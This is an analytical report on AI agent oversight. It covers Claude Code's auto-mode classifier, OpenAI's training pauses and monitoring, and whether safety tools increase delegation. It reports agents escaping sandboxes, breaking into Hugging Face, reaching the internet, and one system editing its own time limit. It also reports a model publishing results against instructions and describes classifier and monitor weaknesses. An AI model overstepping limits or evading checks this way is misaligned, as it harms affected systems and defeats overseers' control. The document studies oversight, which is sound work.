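Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. But in the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly emphasised intervention and sometimes control. One reason they give is that adding a confirmation prompt is often easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done. The easiest oversight tools to build may therefore let people intervene without giving them the knowledge they need to do it well.

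One task shows why checking results isn't enough. The team asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have found each fly's average speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and would have passed an automated check of the answer alone. The scientists at first thought the agent had succeeded, and they found the error only when they reviewed its steps.

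Another task was to classify whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher, given the pseudonym Ryo, checked the data by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the two lines didn't alternate, something had already gone wrong. He could also see the speed threshold that separated a moving leg from a planted one. A trained classifier might have been just as valid, but its decisions would have been harder to inspect.

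Ryo could check the analysis quickly because he knew how flies walk. A full record of the agent's actions would not have helped in the same way. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Few people would read that much to check one answer. A tool that automatically drew Ryo's plot would make oversight quicker while leaving the judgement to him, so it could increase his control.

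Some mistakes don't show up in the plot. The programming language Python starts counting at 0 and MATLAB starts at 1, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks plausible.

Limits set before a run can also fail if the agent is able to change them. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments by Sakana AI's "AI Scientist" exceeded a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. People can also exercise control in advance by giving detailed instructions, but these take effort to write. In one small laboratory experiment, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions than with minimal ones, but was more expensive to run.

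The laboratory's job was to evaluate agents, so its staff probably had more time and expertise for oversight than most users. Their difficulties are therefore convincing evidence that oversight is hard. But the fieldwork can't show how common such errors are, or whether the laboratory would delegate more if checking became easier.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies directly tests whether a safety tool makes people delegate more to AI agents. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to use the same agent with or without a guardrail or monitor, then measuring how much each group delegates. The Munich taxi trial used a similar design to study anti-lock brakes in the 1980s. A limited search found no such experiment with AI agents from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist.

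Several studies include parts of the design. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) comes closest. Its participants see an AI's answer about a video either as text alone or with a graph they can edit. They then say whether, for a similar video, they would reject the AI, use it and verify its output, or delegate the task entirely. The study varies how well people can inspect and correct an answer, but it records only what they say they would delegate, with no real work at stake.

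*DoubleAgents* (2025) follows ten people over two days as they use an agent that lets them set policies and stopping points. It surveys their comfort with delegation before and after, but with only ten people and repeated surveys, it can't separate the effect of the controls from growing familiarity with the agent. *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (2025) varies the reliability of a decision aid while students inflate a virtual balloon that may burst. It is more a test of risk compensation than of delegation, because the students decide how far to inflate the balloon, not how much work to hand over.

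A fuller experiment could use four groups, all working in an isolated environment where the agent can do no real damage:

| Group | What people believe | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No monitor | Nothing |
| 2 | Monitor present | Nothing |
| 3 | No monitor | Blocks dangerous actions |
| 4 | Monitor present | Blocks dangerous actions |

If group 2 delegates more than group 1, believing that a monitor is present is enough to increase delegation. Comparing groups 1 and 3 shows how much harm the monitor prevents when people don't know about it, and comparing groups 3 and 4 shows how much of that protection they lose by changing their behaviour. Researchers could also plant errors that the monitor doesn't catch, to see whether people who believe it is present miss more of them. The experiment should last several weeks, because people may need time to start trusting the monitor and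 hand over larger jobs.

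## Usage records from coding agents, before and after automated approval

Without such an experiment, the best evidence is how people used a real agent before and after its maker added an automated check. The fullest public records are for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which until August 2026 asked users by default to approve each command and file change. Anthropic has published figures from before and after it introduced the check, but it sells the product and decides which figures to release.

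### More delegation without cheaper oversight

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from before automated approval existed. It measures, among other things, the length of a turn, which is the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

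The longest turns grew steadily longer, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models weren't the only cause, and that regular users may have come to trust the agent with bigger jobs. But the product was also improving. After mid-January, the longest turns got somewhat shorter while the number of users was doubling. A change in who uses the agent can therefore change their length, even if nobody changes their habits.

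People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20 percent of the time, compared with over 40 percent for those with 750 sessions. Some of that difference may be because people who reach 750 sessions were keener from the start. Still, many users had stopped approving actions before Anthropic offered them an automated reviewer.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). So they were paying attention, but mostly to steer the work. The figures don't show how often they caught something dangerous. If experienced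 users also had longer turns, they could have interrupted less often per action than new users did.

People were less involved in more complex work. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds because the model used to classify the actions sometimes misclassified those with no human involvement as having some.

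This supports the argument that people will delegate more whether or not oversight becomes less work. But the effort of oversight may still have held some people back. Most turns stayed short, and Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. Constant approval prompts may have been one reason people didn't delegate more, along with distrust and a lack of large jobs to hand over.

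Use of these agents was also growing quickly for other reasons. In an analysis of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Comparing total activity before and after the check was introduced would count this growth as part of the check's effect.

### A company that ran short of reviewers

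*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling each engineer's output with AI, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. The company reached the target in the tenth month, when AI was writing about 90 percent of pull requests.

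| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Although the shares of pull requests that people reviewed and commented on fell, total volume tripled, so people reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. As in the opening example of the developer and her agent, human oversight grew but covered a smaller part of the company's work.

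Substantive human review also stayed slow. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received it took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up with the volume by letting more changes skip human review.

He and colleagues found no sign that quality fell suddenly. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes weren't followed by a disproportionate number of bug fixes. These measures would miss defects that take months to appear or any loss of understanding among the staff.

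AI reviewers already covered 19 percent of the company's pull requests at the start of the period, and late in the period the company began approving some changes automatically, so it isn't a clear example of delegation without cheaper oversight. The automated reviewers were probably both a response to the large volume of code and one reason it could continue. Without them, the company would have had to slow down, hire more reviewers or accept more unchecked code, and its records can't show which it would have chosen.

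Open-source projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined the AI projects of 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. They were therefore already getting less review than others before agents were in use.

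*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors who didn't own the code got less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for purely human work.

### How auto mode works

Anthropic released a preview of its automated check, called auto mode, on 24 March 2026 and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, unless a user or administrator had chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans. The company stopped charging these customers for the check's computation, so oversight became less expensive as well as faster.

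Auto mode treats actions differently depending on how much damage they could do. The agent can read files, search them and edit code inside the project without checks, because developers can usually see and undo those edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the project, go to a classifier, a separate model that judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic says the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something.

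When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software returns to manual approval. If the agent is running unattended, the run ends instead.

Users therefore hear about an action mainly when the classifier flags it as dangerous and the agent can't find another way to proceed. They may not hear about a poor design choice that isn't dangerous. Plans are an exception, because the agent submits them to users for approval. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of these plans, but only 3 percent of the agent's requests to take individual actions.

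At a 3% refusal rate, someone who answers 100 requests a day still says no three times a day, so losing the individual requests is a bigger change than the low rate makes it look. Auto mode will block some of the actions that person would have refused. Other refusals may have had nothing to do with danger, such as when the user wanted the job done differently.

In March, Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. In August it made auto mode the default and recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Premise 2 predicts this kind of expansion, although Anthropic had also tested and strengthened the check in the meantime. By contrast, Zac Hall of 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI had at one point kept its most powerful version of GPT-5.6 out of its own auto mode as an extra precaution.

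### What the check catches and what people catch

Before the August change, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced an ordinary approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. These figures imply that both caught 137 commands and both missed 110. If a typical tester and auto mode had each reviewed every command, together they would have caught 89.6 percent, barely more than auto mode alone.

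The testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Their attention faded, as in other studies of people supervising automation. Shorter sessions wouldn't have solved the problem, because even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. A developer with access to her company's customer database has much more reason to read carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were obviously dangerous. It seems safe to conclude that many people approve such requests without reading them, but 13.6 percent is not a reliable estimate for professionals doing high-stakes work.

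The check's own 89 percent figure also depends on the commands in the test. An earlier test by Anthropic used 52 real cases from its employees' sessions, in which the agent had tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. The check missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

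These cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. For the actions people had caught, the 17 percent miss rate is a comparison with people who were paying attention, and the check did worse. The set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, so the miss rate for those is unknown.

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from customers who allow it to use their data. A model then graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm meant damage such as deleting records from a production database. The agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions.

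This comparison comes from real work, but selection weakens it. It covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic did not report how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode. If they flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, flagged sessions with serious harm would have made up the same share of all sessions in both modes.

People also chose which mode to use. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action himself when he touches production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work that can go seriously wrong, and auto mode will look safer than it is.

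### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic arranged two of the outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied synthetic attacks, and the check's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the check. In tests by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent succeeded with auto mode on. That shows little about the check itself, because only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often in the same tests, at 19.03 percent without automatic review, OpenAI's equivalent feature, and 5.83 percent with it.

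In an independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the preview version on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was deliberately vague. The check missed 81 percent of the actions it should have stopped. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17 percent, because they chose unusually difficult tasks. But vague instructions are common in ordinary work, and most of the misses Anthropic found also involved them.

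Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran auto mode on 682 tasks from a public benchmark where an agent causes harm if it carries out a legitimate request carelessly. The agent did harm in 14.8 percent of tasks with auto mode and 19.7 percent without any approval step. On other tasks, which they designed to be hard to judge from the command alone, the figures were 62.7 and 71.6 percent. They used models from companies other than Anthropic as the agent and the classifier, and ran the version without approval in different software, so the results don't directly measure the product Anthropic's customers use.

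Wu and colleagues built a check that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and judges its effects before letting it take effect in the real one. It did better than Claude Code's built-in check. When they replaced the built-in check with their own, the agent did harm in 10.0 percent of tasks on the public benchmark. They were testing their own check, but the result suggests that today's miss rates are due to a particular design and could fall considerably.

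### How much growth would cancel the benefit

We can now use real figures to calculate the break-even volume, which is the growth in activity that would cancel the harm a tool prevents. The testers missed 86.4 percent of dangerous commands and the check missed 11 percent, so the break-even volume is about 7.8 times the original level of activity. The other comparisons give smaller numbers.

| Comparison | Harmful or missed before | Harmful or missed with auto mode | Break-even volume |
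|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 86.4% | 11% | 7.8 |
| Flagged sessions with manual approval | 6.3% | 2.4% | 2.6 |
| No approval, Wu and colleagues' 682 tasks | 19.7% | 14.8% | 1.3 |
| No approval, Ji and colleagues' vague tasks | 100% | 81% | 1.2 |

Users at business customers that adopted auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests, which is the only published figure for growth. That is far below both break-even volumes from Anthropic's data. Even with the extra work, total harm would fall by 84 percent on the tester figures and by about half on the session figures.

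The break-even volumes from the independent tests are close to 1.25, but those tests compare auto mode with no approval at all. People who had already switched off approval have little reason to delegate more when they turn on auto mode, because they weren't waiting for prompts before. Even a weak check should reduce the harm they do, unless they respond to it by handing over riskier work.

For people who used to approve actions by hand, whether total harm rises depends on how careful they were. If output grows by 25 percent and the automated check misses 11 percent of dangerous actions, harm rises only for reviewers who had been catching more than about 86 percent of them. If the check misses 17 percent, the threshold is about 79 percent. Few of Anthropic's testers can have been that careful, but someone who reads every command before it reaches a live database might be.

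### Why output understates exposure

Pull request counts are convenient but a poor measure of how much an agent does. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests waiting after it stopped at 5 a.m. In those seven hours, the agent might have run many experiments and commands that never became part of a pull request, and any of them could have deleted data or sent it to the wrong place.

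Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code at the company He and colleagues studied rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7 times. Spending isn't a direct measure of agent actions, and some of the increase came from developers switching from another tool. Even so, counting only pull requests would have missed most of the growth in agent activity. Nearly all of this growth came before auto mode was widely available, so auto mode didn't cause it.

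Activity would reach the break-even volume from the tester study if the number of pull requests rose 25 percent and each one involved about six times as many actions. That would be a very large change for one feature to cause.

The session figure measures harm per session, which already includes the effect of longer sessions, so the relevant comparison is with growth in the number of sessions. The same Nuro engineer usually has three or four running in parallel. If he used to run one at a time, his use has grown by more than the break-even volume of 2.6. He would then face more total harm than before, if the session figures applied to him.

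An agent that runs nine times longer between interruptions doesn't necessarily do nine times as much work, so this figure shouldn't be compared directly with the 7.8. It matters for human control because an agent that has misunderstood a job can go much further before anyone notices, and later work may build on the mistake. A bad action that the check misses may then take more work to fix than it did when the user was approving the next step a minute later.

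People may also delegate more dangerous work. Anthropic describes an internal session in which the agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 containers and queued deletions that would have brought down training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode stopped it. A miss rate counts every miss equally, but missing one command like that could do more harm than hundreds of minor blocks prevent. As in the cost models, more dangerous work lowers the break-even volume.

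The 25 percent figure may also overstate auto mode's own effect on output. It comes from customers Anthropic calls adopters, so they or their employers had chosen the feature, and Anthropic doesn't report whether they were already more productive. At the company He and colleagues studied, early adopters of AI tools had been producing far more than their colleagues before they adopted them. But output understates the effect on exposure, and there is no good way to tell how far the two errors cancel out.

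### What the check replaced

All these comparisons depend on how much oversight people would have exercised without auto mode. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users had at some point either switched the checks off or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and many of these rules allowed nearly any command. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules and sends the commands they would have allowed to the classifier.

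Auto mode gives oversight to these users, who had little or none. That is a strong point in its favour, because the people most exposed to harm are also the least likely to have checked carefully without it. But people who were reviewing properly may be worse off, as Anthropic conceded in March. If a reviewer who missed 10 percent of dangerous actions switched to a check that misses 17 percent and gave the agent 25 percent more work, total harm would roughly double.

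The effect of such reviewers depends on their share of dangerous actions, which may be much larger than their share of users. Suppose they oversee 80 percent of all dangerous actions and miss 10 percent of those, while everyone else misses 90 percent. The old miss rate would then average 26 percent, and the break-even volume would be 2.4 times the old volume with a check that misses 11 percent, or 1.5 times with one that misses 17 percent. Auto mode would still reduce total harm at the measured growth in output, but with much less room for error than the tester study suggests.

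The customer accounts include both kinds of user. At Gusto, engineers tired of approval requests were moving towards switching off the checks entirely. Nuro considered that too dangerous to allow, so the need for approval was holding delegation back. The engineer there credits auto mode with making overnight runs possible: "Only auto mode enables this kind of workload." Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, reports the same about the research-heavy stages of its software development. Anthropic chose to feature these satisfied customers, but it had no obvious reason to select them for supporting premise 2.

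Nuro's case also shows that auto mode sometimes had a partly automated alternative. The same engineer had started building his own version, which used a small model to approve about 90 percent of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. He dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode, which usually lets the agent look for another route before a person gets involved. His version would have saved most of the same time while leaving more of the sensitive decisions to people.

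He still reviews anything the agent writes to other teams on his behalf, and the platform manager at Garner Health has blocked auto mode from approving messages to other people. So some users are deciding which decisions to keep, but these are experienced engineers who opted into the feature and thought about its limits. Many of those who got it by default in August won't have thought about its limits. They may also change their habits less than those who opted in, because they didn't adopt auto mode to run more agents.

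The staggered rollout could help separate these effects. Individual and team plans got the new default in August, while customers on enterprise plans and several cloud services still had to opt in. Anthropic could compare how actions, session counts and serious incidents changed in the two groups. The groups differ, and some enterprise customers had already opted in, but most users didn't choose when their default changed. The comparison would therefore remove much of the self-selection behind the 25 percent figure. It would also measure the agents' activity directly instead of inferring it from finished code.

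## Laboratory cases: training pauses, new monitoring and resumed work

Most people who use Claude Code build ordinary software, so their records provide little evidence about premise 4, the step from delegation to faster AI progress. AI companies use agents to build and test the next models, so stopping or restarting that work directly affects progress. OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models three times in 2026 and resumed each time after adding safeguards.

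| What stopped | Trigger | Condition for resuming | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal access to a long-running model (disclosed 20 July) | Unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed | None announced in advance; access returned after tests of new monitoring | Not disclosed |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release (disclosed 18 August) | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs of critical cyber capability in an upcoming model | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
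| Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models (September) | A model in training reached the internet | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and more security testing | 11 days, until 1 October |

In all three cases, agents resumed work after oversight improved, as premise 2 predicts. But in the first and third cases they had no more freedom than before the pause, and in the third a monitor had caused the pause.

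### A model built for long tasks

The first pause involved a model that OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, during limited internal use, the model often kept trying to get past restrictions, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. In one test, staff told it to post its results only to an internal channel, while the test's own instructions called for publishing them. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment and then published the results.

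OpenAI's safeguards mostly checked one action at a time, but over days of work, steps that each look acceptable can produce a result nobody would have approved. After suspending access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole run, can pause it, and prompts the user to review it and decide whether the agent should continue. The company also built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and made long sessions easier to inspect.

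This monitor probably protects human control better than Claude Code's auto mode, because it can send a problem straight to a person instead of leaving the agent to look for another route. That takes more of the person's time. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. The company says this did not weaken the safeguards, but fewer interruptions also mean that the user makes fewer decisions.

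Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine, but it timed out before taking effect. If OpenAI rated this action as minor because it failed, the replay overstated how well the safeguards worked.

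Staff regained only limited access, so the monitor restored delegation to roughly its earlier level. Several weeks later, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

### The August pause

In July, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI had monitors for misbehaving agents but has acknowledged that they weren't active in those tests, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in.

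This is evidence against premise 1. OpenAI had suitable safeguards but went ahead with some of its riskiest work without applying them, as we would expect if the opposing argument is correct.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company first stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results.

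The second trigger was Astra, an upcoming model. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top level of cyber capability in its safety policy. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the policy required.

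The pause led OpenAI to greatly expand its monitoring, which had concentrated on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity continuously and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated reviewers. When a serious alert reaches staff, OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

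OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covered. The company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, when the new requirements were in place, and kept some smaller experiments on hold after that. It gave safety and alignment research priority over capability research in moving to the new environments.

### The September pause

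The next incident tested the new monitoring. A research model in training gained limited internet access from an environment that should have been offline. This almost certainly happened on 20 September, the date given in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which quotes OpenAI's own report at length. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* supports that date, reporting that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives the date as 2 September.

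OpenAI stopped the affected run first and later decided to pause training, evaluation and tool use for its other most capable models, so some of that work may have stopped for fewer than 11 days.

The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, Business Today reports. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, five times as long as the half hour OpenAI had allowed in August. Effective human control requires staff to act on problems quickly as well as notice them quickly, and here they were slow to act.

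In its safety case, the argument that the training was safe enough to run, OpenAI assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. OpenAI still paused its other frontier work and decided never to resume training that model. Without the alert, OpenAI might have continued the run without noticing the problem, so it probably lost up to 11 days of training because of the monitor. Premise 2 leaves out this effect, that better monitoring can give a company reasons to stop work as well as to start it.

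OpenAI decided to resume training only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system with further simulated attacks. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research environments and found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The company then resumed training under tighter limits, replacing live internet access with a stored copy of web pages, as The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports.

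Outsiders can't yet confirm that the new safeguards are adequate. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agent actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

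On 29 October, OpenAI described its expanded monitoring in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Diario TI reports that, for models at least as capable as Astra, the monitoring now covers every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment where the model uses tools. A second reviewer also checks a random 5 percent of the activity that the first detectors did not flag, which lets OpenAI estimate how much those detectors miss.

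OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face break-in through the new system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. No independent check of this result has been published. But even if a real alert took ten times as long, staff would have more than a day to intervene.

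### A release that monitoring did not save

Better monitoring was not enough to get OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra released. OpenAI already had a monitoring system designed to stop unauthorised actions by Astra models, and it had planned a public release for October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the plan. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised.

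The original Astra seems to have passed because the model itself behaved better. In one test before its release, models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says that monitoring cannot replace good alignment, meaning that a model behaves as its developers intend.

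This limits how far premise 2 applies, because an oversight tool can't speed up a release if the company is waiting for something else. But the case is not conclusive. The news came during the September pause, when OpenAI had just found a serious gap in its controls, and the company might have been more willing to rely on monitoring a few months earlier. The delay also applied to only one model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions system cards for GPT-6.2, the safety reports that normally accompany a release.

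### When safeguards are a condition for proceeding

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes safeguards a condition for going ahead. At the High level, OpenAI does not deploy a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the higher Critical level, it must also have safeguards in place during development.

Under this kind of rule, a company can go ahead once it has met every condition. Suppose a model finishes training in week 10, passes its alignment tests in week 14 and has adequate monitoring in week 16. The company can release it in week 16, or in week 14 if a cheaper monitor is ready in week 12. Finishing the monitor even earlier wouldn't help, because the company would still be waiting for the alignment tests. If the model fails those tests, as GPT-6.1 Astra apparently did, the company can't release it even if the monitor is free.

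When monitoring is the last condition for resuming work, a cheaper monitor lets the company resume sooner. The company intended this effect, since it wrote the rule to let work proceed once its safeguards were good enough.

The public could still face more risk, because the rule limits the risk of each release but not the number of releases. If each release has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident, going from two releases a year to three raises the yearly risk from about 2 percent to about 3 percent.

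The rule also depends on who decides that the safeguards are adequate. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Those leaders also have commercial reasons to release the model. OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release less than four weeks after saying that the model might be Critical. The speed could reflect an intense effort by a large company or a standard that was easier to meet than it sounds, and outsiders have little way to tell which.

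The companies also faced some pressure to pause. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public and appeared to be competing to look more attentive to safety. A visible pause might help a company's reputation more than it hurts its schedule.

Safeguards can also give a company a reason not to pause. In August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than three weeks later, Fortune reported that Anthropic had paused some training too, which suggests that incidents can still outweigh a company's confidence in its safeguards.

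### Cheaper classifiers and a weaker pledge

Anthropic has greatly reduced the compute that one kind of safeguard requires. Its 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* introduced programs that screen conversations to stop people from getting help with dangerous weapons. These classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by about 23 percent. Anthropic later reported that a newer version added only about 1 percent. The classifiers guard against misuse by people and don't supervise agents, but they show how quickly the overhead of an automated check can fall.

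Such a drop directly increases volume only modestly. With a fixed amount of computing power, a company whose checks add 23 percent to the computing each task needs could run about 22 percent more tasks if they added only 1 percent. If OpenAI's monitoring overhead fell from 20 percent to 1 percent, it could run about 19 percent more of the work it monitors. Both increases are well below the break-even volumes from Anthropic's data on auto mode.

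A company could instead spend the savings on checking more of its work. OpenAI's system uses its cheapest detectors everywhere and its expensive reviewers only where something looks wrong, which makes it affordable to cover far more activity. The cost models predicted that a deployer would buy more review when the price fell. A safeguard that ends a pause is likely to affect delegation more than cheaper review does, because it affects whether any of the work happens.

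That effect depends on companies keeping their rules. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. It dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. When a missing safeguard no longer stops development, a cheaper one can't make the work happen sooner and only adds protection to it.

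Anthropic's revision therefore supports the opposing argument and fits the racing models, in which companies keep going because they fear falling behind. OpenAI's behaviour was closer to premise 1. In September 2026, it repeated a commitment to slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and it had recently slowed or stopped such work despite some disadvantage to itself. The same monitor could speed up work at a company that follows such a rule, but only make work safer at one that has dropped it.

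Monitoring may also become harder. OpenAI's current system relies partly on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI knows this reasoning doesn't always reveal a model's motives. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) studies indirect measures of how much the reasoning reveals and concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way. If this is right, a company with a strict monitoring rule will have to find a replacement or wait longer before proceeding.

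### From resumed work to faster research

Premise 4 concerns delegation, but OpenAI's safeguards could speed up AI progress even if staff never hand any research to an agent. Reinforcement learning makes models more capable, and a monitor can let the company restart it sooner. The gain is limited to the delay the monitor avoids. If the August pause would have lasted four weeks without the new monitoring, the monitoring saved two weeks of training on the affected models.

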